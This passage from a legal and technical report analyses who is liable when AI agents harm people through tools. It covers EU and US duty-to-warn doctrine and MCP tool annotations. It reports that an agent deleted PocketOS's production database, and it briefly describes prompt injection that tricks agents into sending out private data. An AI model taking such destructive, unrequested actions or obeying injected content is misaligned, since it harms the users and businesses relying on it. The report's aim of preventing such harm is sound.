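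The directive does not impose liability for pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Contract claims and other claims under national law remain available.

Article 8 gives an injured person several possible defendants. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made it defective. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too. Distributors and some online platforms become liable if they fail to identify a responsible company within a month.

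If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. That company can then seek a contribution from the others. As an exception, a manufacturer may agree with a small software company not to seek a contribution from it if its component proves defective. Such an agreement affects only how the companies share the cost.

Under Article 13, a company cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm. If a defective hotplate burned a chemist, the maker would owe the same compensation even if the agent host had failed to ask for confirmation. The maker could owe less if the chemist had been careless.

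Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so a clause in the hotplate's API terms that made the deployer responsible for everything an agent does would not defeat the chemist's claim. The injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In most cases, the right to sue ends ten years after the product went on the market.

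### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and at least five had done so by the start of that month. In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) listed Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia as finished. Reed Smith had reported in the summer that Lithuania had finished too. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

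Wolf Theiss found that Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia had drafted laws but not passed them. In August, Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, though some of these countries may have made progress since.

The delays matter because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Until a late country passes a law to implement the directive, an injured person there must generally rely on its existing law, which judges have to interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products that went on the market on or after 9 December.

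Older products, normally including a hotplate first sold in 2025, stay under the 1985 rules everywhere. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, and a software update can be a substantial modification. An update that let agents control the hotplate might qualify if it increased the danger and changed the hotplate's purpose in a way the original risk assessment had not foreseen.

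The directive is now the Union's main system of no-fault liability for harm from AI because the Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving the withdrawn directive.

### PocketOS and the hotplate

Suppose an agent heats a solvent on the hotplate while the fume hood is off. The vapour catches fire, burns a chemist and scorches the laboratory's bench. The table compares these losses with those from the deleted database, assuming that the claimant can prove a defect and, for Europe, that the new rules apply.

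| Loss | American product liability | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| The chemist's burn | Covered | Covered, even though it happened at work |
| The laboratory's bench | Covered as other property | Not covered, because the bench is for professional use only |
| The hotplate itself | Left to contract | Not covered |
| PocketOS's business records | Probably left to contract | Not covered |
| The rental companies' lost business | Not covered | Not covered |
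| A private customer's family photos, stored with the same host | Unsettled | Covered, unless the customer gets them back free of charge |

PocketOS's claim would probably fail in both the United States and Europe, for different reasons. In the United States, PocketOS could plausibly argue that the API is a product, but the economic loss rule would then probably bar the claim. In Europe, Railway's software would probably qualify as a product, but the new rules would not cover the loss because PocketOS is a company and used the data professionally. The deletion also happened in April 2026, before those rules could apply.

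As the family photos example shows, whether the law covers a loss has little to do with Railway's conduct. The same `volumeDelete` call, with the same missing warning, could make a host liable to a hobbyist in Germany but leave a business customer with only its contract to rely on. A broader duty to warn agents would not change that unless the law also changed which losses it covers.

The chemist's case is much easier at this stage, because the hotplate is a tangible product in both systems and a burn is the kind of harm that product liability has always covered. If a different company owns the cloud service that relays the agent's commands, an American court might still have to decide whether that service is a product. In Europe, the chemist could sue the hotplate's manufacturer for a defect in the service if the manufacturer had consented to its use with the hotplate.

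## The duty to warn when someone else completes the system

The hotplate's maker could tell the burned chemist that nothing was wrong with the plate, which heated to 280 °C because another company's agent sent that setting. Makers of pumps, tyres and power tools have used similar defences for decades when their products hurt someone only in combination with another company's. In these cases, American courts have worked out when a supplier must warn about a combination and when it may leave the warning to someone closer to the person at risk.

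### Hazards of the supplier's own product

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, from the 1960s, sets out the basic duty in section 388. A supplier must take reasonable care to warn users if it knows or has reason to know that its product is likely to be dangerous for the use it is supplied for, and has no reason to believe that they will realise the danger. Under the "reason to know" standard, a supplier must draw the obvious conclusions from facts it already has, such as customer complaints, but does not have to go looking for dangers.

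A hotplate with only a dial is meant to be used by someone standing in front of it. A maker that adds a network API is supplying it for software to operate, perhaps with nobody in the room, so the dangers of unattended heating become dangers of the intended use.

Section 388 is harder to apply when the danger lies partly in something another company made. The component parts doctrine, in section 5 of the Third Restatement, protects many suppliers in that position. The maker of a component is liable for harm from a finished product in only two cases:

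- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The doctrine's reasoning is that a company selling a part cannot follow the development of everything its customers build with it. But the doctrine does not excuse the company from warning about the part's own hazards. In *Webb*, the California Supreme Court said that a dangerous product without adequate warnings is itself defective. The hotplate's maker could not avoid warning about solvent vapour on the grounds that the hotplate was a component of a customer's automated laboratory.

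### Hazards of another company's product

*O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), decided by the state's Supreme Court, is the leading California case on other companies' products. Patrick O'Neil supervised equipment repairs on an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967, and in 2004 he developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. At least 20 years before he came aboard, Crane had supplied valves for the ship and Warren Pumps had supplied pumps. By the time he arrived, the Navy had replaced the original asbestos seals inside them with other companies' parts. Neither Crane nor Warren had supplied the asbestos insulation on the outside.

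O'Neil's family argued that both companies could foresee that asbestos would be used with their equipment. The court held that foreseeability alone was not enough for a claim in strict liability or negligence. A manufacturer is liable for harm from another company's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if the manufacturer participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. Otherwise, the court said, match manufacturers would have to warn about the dangers of igniting dynamite. Companies would have to become experts in each other's products, which they can't control and earn nothing from, and consumers would get too many warnings, some of them possibly conflicting.

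Two earlier cases illustrate the exceptions. In one, a worker developed lung disease from dust released when power tools ground metal with abrasive discs. The dust came from the discs and the metal, but the tools had no other use, and the discs were harmless without the tools' power. In the other, a manufacturer designed a shaker bin for a particular spot in a factory, close to an exposed rotating shaft that the factory's owner had installed. The shaft caught the arm of a worker who was cleaning the bin.

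The hotplate resembles the power tools because its heat releases the vapour from somebody else's solvent. The provider of a weather API would have a much better defence if an accurate forecast led an agent to make a foolish decision.

In *Ramos v. Brenntag*, the California Supreme Court later refused to extend the component parts doctrine to a foundry worker's claim against suppliers. He had sued over fumes and dust from materials that he used as the suppliers intended. The law firm Severson explains that the doctrine did not bar his claim because the supplied metal had allegedly injured him directly during manufacturing, rather than through a finished product. A chemist hurt by a hotplate while an agent runs an experiment is in a similar position.

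In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the other exception, substantial participation, to a claim against Google over an AI chatbot. Google would not have supplied a component if the chatbot company had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Megan Garcia alleged that Google contributed directly to the chatbot, including by providing computing services without which it could not have existed. The judge found that this level of involvement, if true, could amount to substantial participation. When ruling on a separate claim of aiding and abetting, the judge also stressed that Google had tailored its services to this customer. Google denied having made any part of the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

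A provider that offers everyone the same API on the same terms looks more like the publisher of public technology. A provider whose engineers build an integration with one agent host is more likely to have a duty to warn, though collaboration does not always create one. The Florida judge cited an earlier decision in which the court found that a company that had designed car seats with a carmaker had not substantially participated in integrating them.

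### *DeVries* and the three rival rules

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result on similar facts. Two Navy veterans, Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries, developed cancer after serving on ships equipped with pumps, blowers and turbines from five manufacturers. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended. The manufacturers delivered much of it without asbestos, known as "bare-metal" equipment, and the Navy added the asbestos later.

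The veterans and their wives sued the equipment manufacturers for negligent failure to warn. They apparently believed that the Navy was immune, and the companies that had made the asbestos were bankrupt. If they had been warned, the workers could presumably have worn respirators.

Lower courts had been applying three different rules to cases like this:

- Under the **foreseeability rule**, a manufacturer may be liable if it could foresee that customers would use its product with the dangerous part, even if the product did not need that part. The appeal court had applied this rule in favour of the veterans.
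- Under the **bare-metal defence**, a manufacturer is not liable for a part that it did not make, sell or install, even if its product needed the part and the manufacturer knew of the danger.
- Under the **required-part rule**, foreseeing the combination is not enough, but a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the part and it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous.

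The justices chose the required-part rule by six votes to three. The rule applies only if the combined product is dangerous when used as intended and, as under section 388, the manufacturer has no reason to expect users to recognise the danger.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, thought the foreseeability rule would force manufacturers to imagine every possible combination and warn about all of them, which would be costly and lead to "overwarning users". The bare-metal defence, however, required too little of manufacturers. A company that knows its turbine needs a dangerous part knows as much about the danger as a company whose turbine is dangerous by itself. It may also know more than the part's maker, who may know only that the part could be used in many different products.

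The manufacturers replied that even the required-part rule would produce too many warnings. Kavanaugh answered that the rule applied only in narrow circumstances, and that the majority knew of no substantial problem with excessive warnings in places that already had it. He added that one more warning would be little extra work for a company that already had to warn about its own product.

The rule also applies in three situations where, in the majority's view, the product in effect requires the part:

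1. The manufacturer directs customers to incorporate the part.
2. The manufacturer includes the part itself and knows that customers will have to replace it with a similar one.
3. The product would be useless without the part.

*DeVries* is binding only in maritime law, which has traditionally shown special concern for sailors, and the majority expressly declined to set a rule for other cases. On land, the highest courts of New York and Maryland had already adopted versions of the required-part rule, while California follows *O'Neil*. *O'Neil* and *DeVries* differ less than their outcomes suggest, because O'Neil's family had no evidence that the pumps and valves needed asbestos to work. The California court acknowledged that a claimant would have a stronger argument if a product required a dangerous part or its maker specified one. It left that question open but noted that its policy objections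 would remain.

Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, would have kept what he called the traditional rule, that a manufacturer need warn only about its own product. He argued that the maker of the dangerous product understands the danger best, and that making others share the duty weakens its incentive to warn. He thought consumers expect this division too, since someone who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about knives, not about undercooked meat. He also found the new test vague, because it was unclear when a part was "required" and not merely preferable, or why a whole ship was not one integrated product whose suppliers must all warn about each other's parts. Finally, he argued that it was unfair to impose a duty decades after the sale on companies that could no longer perform it.

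### Whether an agent is like a required part

In an analogy with *DeVries*, the API corresponds to the turbine and the agent to the asbestos. The comparison at first favours the provider, because an ordinary API doesn't require an agent. People's own programs can call it, and did so for years before agents existed. The provider can foresee that some customers will connect agents, but *DeVries* and *O'Neil* both hold that foreseeing a combination is not enough to create a duty to warn.

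A provider is in a weaker position if its set-up guide tells customers to connect a particular coding assistant, because that comes close to directing them to incorporate a part. Merely stating that the API works with such assistants is probably safe, because under *O'Neil* compatibility is not enough to create a duty to warn. A hotplate sold with a built-in agent would resemble the equipment with replaceable parts if the maker knew that the developer of the agent's model would retire it and that customers would have to choose another.

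The argument for a duty is strongest for MCP servers, because their tool descriptions are written for a model to read. Other programs can call such a server, but few customers would have a reason to install one without an agent. A court could therefore find that the server is useless without an agent, even though the API behind it is not. The provider might then have a duty to warn agents' users about a command reached through the server, but not about the same command reached directly through the API.

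That result would discourage providers from building proper interfaces for agents. A company that built one, with descriptions and safety labels, would take on a duty that a competitor could avoid by leaving agents to work out the raw API for themselves. Gorsuch's complaint about vagueness is also somewhat persuasive here. An agent may be connected to ten tools from ten companies, and it would make no sense to require its calendar provider to warn about the hotplate.

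The comparison has a deeper weakness, however, because the added part did the harm in *DeVries*, whereas an agent usually only sends a command to the tool that does the harm, as when the plate burns the chemist. The agent is more like a careless operator than like asbestos, and the duty to warn has long covered dangers from foreseeable misuse by careless operators. If a court sees the agent that way, the provider's duty comes from section 388 and the claimant doesn't need *DeVries*.

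On this view, the provider would have to warn about what its tool does, such as releasing vapour or deleting files permanently. It would not have to warn that language models sometimes guess or disregard instructions, because the model is another company's product and its developer knows more about how it behaves. Gorsuch's example of the knife seller divides the duty to warn in the same way.

Some hazards come partly from the tool and partly from the agent using it. A command that acts at once, without confirmation, may be safe enough in a script that a programmer has written and tested. It is more dangerous when an agent can compose it in seconds while trying to solve some other problem. *O'Neil* leaves room for a duty to warn here, because it quotes New York's highest court on cases in which two sound products create a dangerous condition together and the maker of each has a duty to warn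 about it. If that duty applies, the provider would have to tell customers that the command has no confirmation step, which is a fact about its own tool even though it matters mainly because of agents.

Customers can also create the danger by removing a safeguard, for example by setting the agent host to approve every call automatically. New York courts have dealt with a similar problem in machinery. Pfotenhauer's *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* describes a worker who lost a hand and forearm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed its safety guard. The grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard. Between the two companies, the jury assigned 95 percent of the liability to the employer and 5 percent to the manufacturer. It held the worker responsible for a third of the total.

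New York's highest court held in that case that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even after someone else has substantially modified its product. The New York Appellate Division's *Gian v. Cincinnati Inc* (2005) restates the rule and adds that a manufacturer may have to warn of the consequences of using a machine with its safety devices disabled. In another New York case, available on FindLaw, the manufacturer had learned that its customer planned to disable the safety devices, and the judges left for trial the question of whether the manufacturer had warned the customer adequately. A tool provider that knows its customers routinely switch off confirmation prompts would find it hard to argue that the prompts made a warning unnecessary.

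### When a supplier may leave the warning to someone else

A supplier does not always have to warn the person its product might hurt. That person may already know of the danger, or another party may be better placed to explain it. American courts apply four related rules.

| Rule | When the supplier need not warn the person at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious danger | The danger is plain to see, and the supplier can expect users to notice it. | A kitchen knife is sharp. |
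| Sophisticated user | People with the user's training know of the danger, or should. | A certified technician heats pipes that contain refrigerant. |
| Learned intermediary | The supplier of a prescription drug or medical device has adequately warned the doctor. | A doctor prescribes a drug with side effects. |
| Sophisticated intermediary | The supplier has warned its buyer, or sold to an expert buyer, and reasonably relies on the buyer to warn others. | A shop rents out skis after the maker of the bindings has warned it about unsuitable boots. |

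The refrigerant example comes from *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), in which California adopted the sophisticated user rule. An air-conditioning technician heated a pipe, and the refrigerant left inside gave off a harmful gas, a risk the trade had known about for decades. The test is what members of the trade generally know or should know, so it did not matter whether this technician knew of the risk. One reason for the rule is that people who keep reading warnings about familiar dangers may start to ignore warnings in general.

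A trained chemist should know that hot solvents give off vapour, but would not learn from that training whether the plate's API skips a check that its front panel performs. The rule covers only dangers that are common knowledge in the trade, and the quirks of one company's interface rarely are. A model may well have more of this knowledge than the chemist, but it is unsettled whether the law would treat the model's knowledge as the chemist's.

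The sophisticated intermediary rule is more useful to a tool provider because it can apply even when the person at risk doesn't know about the danger. California formally adopted it in *Webb v. Special Electric*. During the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. Traces of crocidolite ended up in Johns-Manville's cement pipe. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled the dusty pipe for about ten years without seeing any warning on it, and in 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma.

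The jury assigned 49 percent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 percent to Special Electric and 33 percent to others. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, which had argued that it had no duty to warn such a knowledgeable buyer. The California Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to overturn it.

Under the rule the court adopted, the supplier must prove two things. The first is that it adequately warned its buyer, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. The second is that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people further along. To decide whether the reliance was reasonable, a jury considers how serious the risk was, how likely the buyer was to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned those people directly.

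Special Electric could not show that it met either requirement. The evidence conflicted on whether it had consistently warned Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but nothing established that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other kinds. At least one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was no evidence that Special Electric had ever relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s.

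Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but thought the rule too generous to suppliers. In her view, warning a direct buyer costs almost nothing, so a supplier should have to do it unless it knows the buyer is actually aware of the danger. She also suspected that two decades of advances in information technology had given suppliers of raw materials ways to reach the final users.

The jury assigned Special Electric nearly a fifth of the fault, even though the company had earned a commission without ever taking possession of the asbestos and its buyer was as expert as any in the country. A tool provider that gives no warning risks a similar outcome. It can reasonably expect an agent host or deployer to bear more of the fault than it does, but not necessarily all of it.

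### Whether the agent host or the deployer is an intermediary

An agent host resembles an intermediary in one important way, because a warning in a tool's description reaches the model only through the host, which also decides whether a person sees it. In other ways the two differ. Johns-Manville bought asbestos and sold pipe, whereas a host neither buys the tool nor resells it. The host often has no contract with the provider, and the provider may not know which hosts its customers use. If the agent calls the API directly, the host may never receive the tool's description.

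Even if a court accepted the host as an intermediary, the provider would have to show that relying on it was reasonable. The three factors in *Webb* mostly count against the provider:

- **Seriousness of the risk.** The court said that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask about the buyer's warning practices. By that standard, a company whose tool can start a fire or erase a business's records should find out what hosts do with its warnings. The provider of a tool that only looks up train times could safely assume more.
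- **Likelihood that the host will pass on the warning.** Since MCP does not oblige hosts to ask for confirmation, a provider can't assume that every host will. The court also said that a supplier may not ignore known facts suggesting that a warning will not get through, and published accounts of agents misusing tools are facts of that kind. The Restatement's commentary adds that an intermediary may hold back a warning that makes its own product less attractive. A host that advertises how much its agent can do without interruption has such a motive.
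- **Whether the provider could warn people directly.** A seller of raw asbestos had no list of the people who would one day handle the pipe. An API provider has an account record for each customer, can usually send email, and answers every call its API receives. Cantil-Sakauye's point about information technology applies to it with full force.

To rely reasonably on a host, the provider would therefore have to state the specific hazard in a form the host can recognise, check that the hosts it recommends show that statement to the model or to a person, and stop relying on any host it knows omits the statement. It would struggle to claim that it had relied on a host it did not know existed.

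The deployer is a more natural intermediary, though it is often the customer. When only the deployer's property is at risk, warning the deployer directly warns the party at risk. The intermediary rule matters when the agent might hurt someone else, such as one of the laboratory's staff.

A Californian appeal court's decision about ski bindings, described in *Webb*, is a close parallel. The manufacturer knew that its bindings did not release properly with certain untreated boots. It told the rental shop how to recognise and treat them but did not warn individual skiers. The appeal court held that this was enough, because the manufacturer had no effective way of reaching the skiers and the shop had its own legal duty towards them. Likewise, a laboratory can check the fume hood and instruct its staff, while the hotplate's maker can do neither. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning covers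 a burned employee, because the court in *Webb* said that different considerations might apply between employers and employees and gave no view on them.

The deployer can pass on only the warnings it has seen. A warning that appears only in a tool's description may reach only the model, and the maker cannot rely on the model to warn the staff as it might rely on a buyer. To use the laboratory as an intermediary, the maker would have to warn the person who sets up the agent. That person could then tell the staff and add "never heat solvents unless the hood is running" to the agent's instructions.

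### When agents start using an old tool

Many APIs and devices are older than the agents that now operate them. A maker that sold a networked hotplate in 2019 could say it had no reason at the time to expect an AI agent to run it. Whether the maker must now warn its customers depends on the post-sale duty to warn, which most American states recognise in some form.

Section 10 of the Third Restatement imposes this duty when a reasonable seller would give a warning, which means that all of four conditions are true:

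1. The seller is aware, or ought reasonably to be aware, of a substantial risk of harm from the product.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can communicate a warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The duty can arise even if the product was not defective when it was sold. It worries manufacturers because it has no obvious end. Ross (2003) writes in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* that Henderson and Twerski, who led the drafting of the Third Restatement's rules on product liability, called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty".

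Not every court has accepted section 10. A Pennsylvania appeal court rejected it in *DeSantis v. Frick Co* (Lally-Green, 1999). Frick had installed an industrial freezer in 1964. In 1993 a valve ruptured and released ammonia, which killed a worker, Angela DeSantis. By then the industry had developed devices that made such ruptures less likely, but Frick had not told the freezer's owner about them. The court held that, under Pennsylvania law, the claim required a defect at the time of sale. It added that the claim would have failed under section 10 anyway, partly because the plant had changed hands and a fire had destroyed most of Frick's customer records.

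In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire reached the opposite conclusion and predicted that New Hampshire would adopt section 10. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car made by Textron. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron could also easily have traced this car, because its dealer used to order replacement stickers. The car had a warning on the dashboard, where someone riding on the back would not see it. Similarly, an agent working through an API would not see a warning that appears only on the provider's website.

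An API provider resembles Textron more than Frick. It knows who its customers are and can write to all of them cheaply, so the usual reasons for limiting the duty are weak. It may not be able to tell which customers use agents, because an agent's requests can look like any other program's, but it could write to everyone whose credentials permit dangerous commands. Under the Restatement's commentary, the people warned need not be the original buyers, as long as they can reduce the risk. An agent host that can block a dangerous command for all its users would qualify.

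Pennsylvania's highest court has also dealt with a warning that never reached the product's owners. Lally-Green describes how the engine maker Avco discovered a defective oil pump in its helicopter engines and told the helicopter's manufacturer, Hughes. Hughes did not tell the owners, and a helicopter with one of these engines crashed, killing two people. Both companies were liable. By analogy, an agent host that received a provider's safety notice and did nothing with it could be liable, and the provider could still be liable too.

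A seller must usually act on risks that come to its attention, but it does not have to monitor every customer's use constantly. It also does not have to warn everyone who has an older version each time it improves a design. A provider that releases a safer interface for agents would not have to write to everyone using the old one for that reason alone, but it might have to if it received reports that agents had caused serious damage through the old interface.

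Courts may also not need a separate duty "after sale" for APIs. A freezer leaves the factory once, but an API provider supplies its service again with every call and every new credential. A court could apply the ordinary duty under section 388 each time, based on what the provider knows that day. Gorsuch's objection to imposing duties on companies that can no longer perform them would then carry little weight, because the provider could change its warning at any time.

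### The rules applied to PocketOS

Leaving aside the limits on recoverable losses, PocketOS would do better to rely on section 388 than on *DeVries*. Railway's API did not require an agent, and although Railway had promoted an MCP server to users of Cursor, PocketOS's agent never used it. But Railway's own command carried out the deletion, so Railway could not attribute the danger entirely to another company. It could argue that any software developer knows what a delete command does. That argument would not cover the more specific facts that the API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour undo window and that the backups would disappear from view, just as Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos did not establish that it knew about crocidolite. Railway would also struggle to show that it had relied on Cursor to warn PocketOS, since a direct call carried no tool description for Cursor to pass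 on. Its best argument against a post-sale duty is that it had little time to warn, because its support staff had learned of the earlier customer's loss only days before. However, Railway could have emailed all its customers the explanation that the staff gave on the forum.

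## What tool interfaces can declare about risks and usage limits

An email from Railway would have reached people at PocketOS, but not the agent about to send the command. To warn an agent or its host, a tool provider has to put the warning in the interface, as a label, a description, an error message or a limit on a credential. Most of these signals are older than AI agents, and many exist to protect the provider's servers. MCP's tool annotations are newer and come closest to a hazard label.

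### The four annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has included tool annotations since March 2025. Besides a display title, there are four, each with a true-or-false value that the provider may leave out. The definitions below come from *Class ToolAnnotations*, an MCP reference page for programmers, and the uses come from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a blog post by MCP's maintainers.

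| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a host can do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not create, update or delete data in any system. | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, not just additions. | True | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect. | False | Retry after a failure |
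| `openWorldHint` | The tool can interact with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as a web search does. | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent picks a deletion tool marked as destructive, the host can list the files and wait for approval. The maintainers say this is the most common use of annotations.

A host that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that can change and destroy things, do more damage when repeated and bring in outside content. The maintainers made the labels optional to keep servers easy to write, and because the defaults are pessimistic, a provider gains nothing by omitting them. But the host then treats an unlabelled weather tool the same as an unlabelled tool that erases databases. Omitting the labels may make a strict host cautious, but it doesn't warn anyone about a particular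 danger.

The hotplate example shows how little the labels can express. Heating changes the plate's surroundings, so the tool is not read-only, and it deals with one device, so it is not open-world. Setting the plate to 280 °C twice has the same effect as setting it once, so the command is idempotent unless each call restarts a timer. Whether heating is destructive is less clear, because the definition contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, a distinction that fits files better than physical processes. A careful maker would set the destructive label to "true". The hotplate would then have the same four labels as a tool that overwrites a spreadsheet cell, with no mention of heat, vapour or a fume hood.

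### Why the specification calls them hints

The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files.

When contributors first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a flag that it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even titles. As a compromise, the project called every annotation a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. According to the maintainers, most hosts treat any installed server as trusted and make no further distinctions.

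Trust matters less for warnings than for reassurances. If a host relies on a false read-only label, it skips a prompt that might have prevented a loss. Relying on a false destructive label only adds an unnecessary prompt. Too many such prompts would annoy users, but the risk of dishonest servers is a poor reason for an honest provider to omit a warning.

The maintainers also acknowledge that the hints do not help a model resist malicious instructions hidden in, for example, a calendar entry. The hints do not enforce anything either, so anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data elsewhere should use network controls or run the tool in an isolated environment.

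A label on one tool also can't describe the danger of combining it with others. The maintainers borrow an example from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally a "lethal trifecta". An attacker who controls some of the content can trick an agent with all three into sending out the private data. An email search tool may therefore be harmless in one session and dangerous in another. Similarly, heating the hotplate to 280 °C is much safer if the agent also has a tool that reports whether the hood is on.

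### How many providers and hosts use them

MCP is very widely used. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July release. No comparable figure exists for the share of tools that have annotations. The maintainers say only that coverage is uneven and that many servers have none.

Even the MCP project's own example server, Everything, which demonstrates the protocol's features to developers, had annotations on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026. That month, the project accepted a contribution that labelled them all (olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*).

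Hosts had not made much use of the annotations either. When the maintainers wrote their post in March 2026, no host let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest thing they found in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users had turned on. That figure measures how many people want to block all changes, so it is at best indirect evidence about the annotations.

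The maintainers partly blame a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents dislike confirmation prompts and prefer to isolate the agent, whereas large organisations want more annotations than MCP has.

### Proposals for more annotations

The March post listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features. In April the Model Context Protocol project chartered a Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by people from GitHub and OpenAI, to consider them together. The charter puts four drafts on the group's agenda. The group can only recommend changes.

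Two of the drafts would help a provider give warnings. "Tool Resolution" would let a host check with the server before a call to see which labels apply to the call's inputs. The hotplate's server could then return different labels for 40 °C and 290 °C, whereas a fixed label has to cover the worst case. The other draft, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", comes from GitHub and OpenAI. Trial code for it by kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, lets a server declare how severe an outcome could be, what kind of data is involved and where the data goes. A July copy of the Model Context Protocol's agenda still listed both proposals as drafts.

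A post dated 13 March 2026 on a development copy of the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog described a `reversibleHint`, which would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. This hint would have been the most useful addition for a customer like PocketOS, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for the July release lists no changes to the annotations.

Two other changes in that release do help providers warn. First, input schemas may now use every keyword in the 2020 version of JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing data. The hotplate's maker can set a maximum temperature and make one limit depend on another, for instance by allowing less time at higher temperatures.

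The second is a new way for a server to pause a call and ask the user to confirm it, so the warning comes just before the risky action and applies to that call. The server returns its question, and the host sends the call again with the answer. Earlier versions could also ask, but only over a connection that stayed open, which was difficult for servers that handle each request separately. Supabase, a database host whose server works this way, said in the release announcement that it could now ask users to confirm a query that would delete data.

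In late November, the Model Context Protocol's page for the interest group still listed its main questions as open, including whether to add more fixed labels, labels that change between calls, or labels on a tool's responses. The next release is due on 30 March 2027. The protocol's release schedule, announced in November, requires proposals to be final two and a half months beforehand, so a new annotation that is not ready by mid-January will have to wait until September.

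Other companies have developed their own vocabularies. The data company Databricks' *Interface* page describes a single `effect` label, which triggers an approval step if its value is "write", "update" or "destructive". Puppeteer, which is software for controlling a browser, has a *WebMCPAnnotation interface* for tools that web pages offer to agents. It includes a read-only hint and a flag for forms that submit themselves, but no destructive label. A provider that wants every host to recognise its warning would have to express it in several ways.

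### Older signals

Free text is the most flexible signal. In MCP, most of it goes in the tool's description. The specification has no field for a rate limit. It recommends using the description to state how long the server will keep temporary data, such as a shopping basket. The hotplate's maker could likewise write "Run only under a working fume hood" there. But a host cannot check a sentence as reliably as it can check a number, and the quality of the text depends on who wrote it.

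For example, the *volume_delete* page in Glama's directory of MCP servers lists no annotations for a tool that deletes Railway volumes. The tool's description recommends it for "storage cleanup" and advises users to run `volume_backup` first. If `volume_backup` makes an ordinary Railway backup, this advice was dangerous before Railway changed its API, because deleting a volume also removed its backups from the dashboard.

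HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, has more formal signals for traffic. A server that has received too many requests can reply with status 429, "Too Many Requests", and add a `Retry-After` header with a number of seconds or a date. Many APIs also send headers that show how many requests the caller has left and when the count will reset. The header names vary, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has worked on a common format. A program can follow these headers without interpreting a sentence. Some providers still put part of the information into words. The *Delete a volume* page from Sail Research, a cloud company, documents an error with the code `rate_limited` and a message to retry once some of the organisation's other requests have finished.

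Usage limits don't protect anyone from a single harmful call. Even a limit of one request a minute would have allowed the command that deleted PocketOS's database.

The type of web request can also signal risk. Many APIs use HTTP DELETE requests for deletions, so a host could hold those for approval. But Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which commands of every kind normally go to the same address. The request that Abdelwahab reproduced shows that the agent sent `volumeDelete` as a POST request, which GraphQL also uses for harmless changes, so a host that held only DELETE requests would have let it through.

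Credential scopes are stronger than any of these signals because the server enforces them, but they can be broad. The cloud company Akamai's API uses the same scope, `volumes:read_write`, for modifying and deleting storage volumes, so a deployer who lets an agent modify volumes also lets it delete them. Akamai's *Delete a volume* page warns that deletion "cannot be undone", but only in prose.

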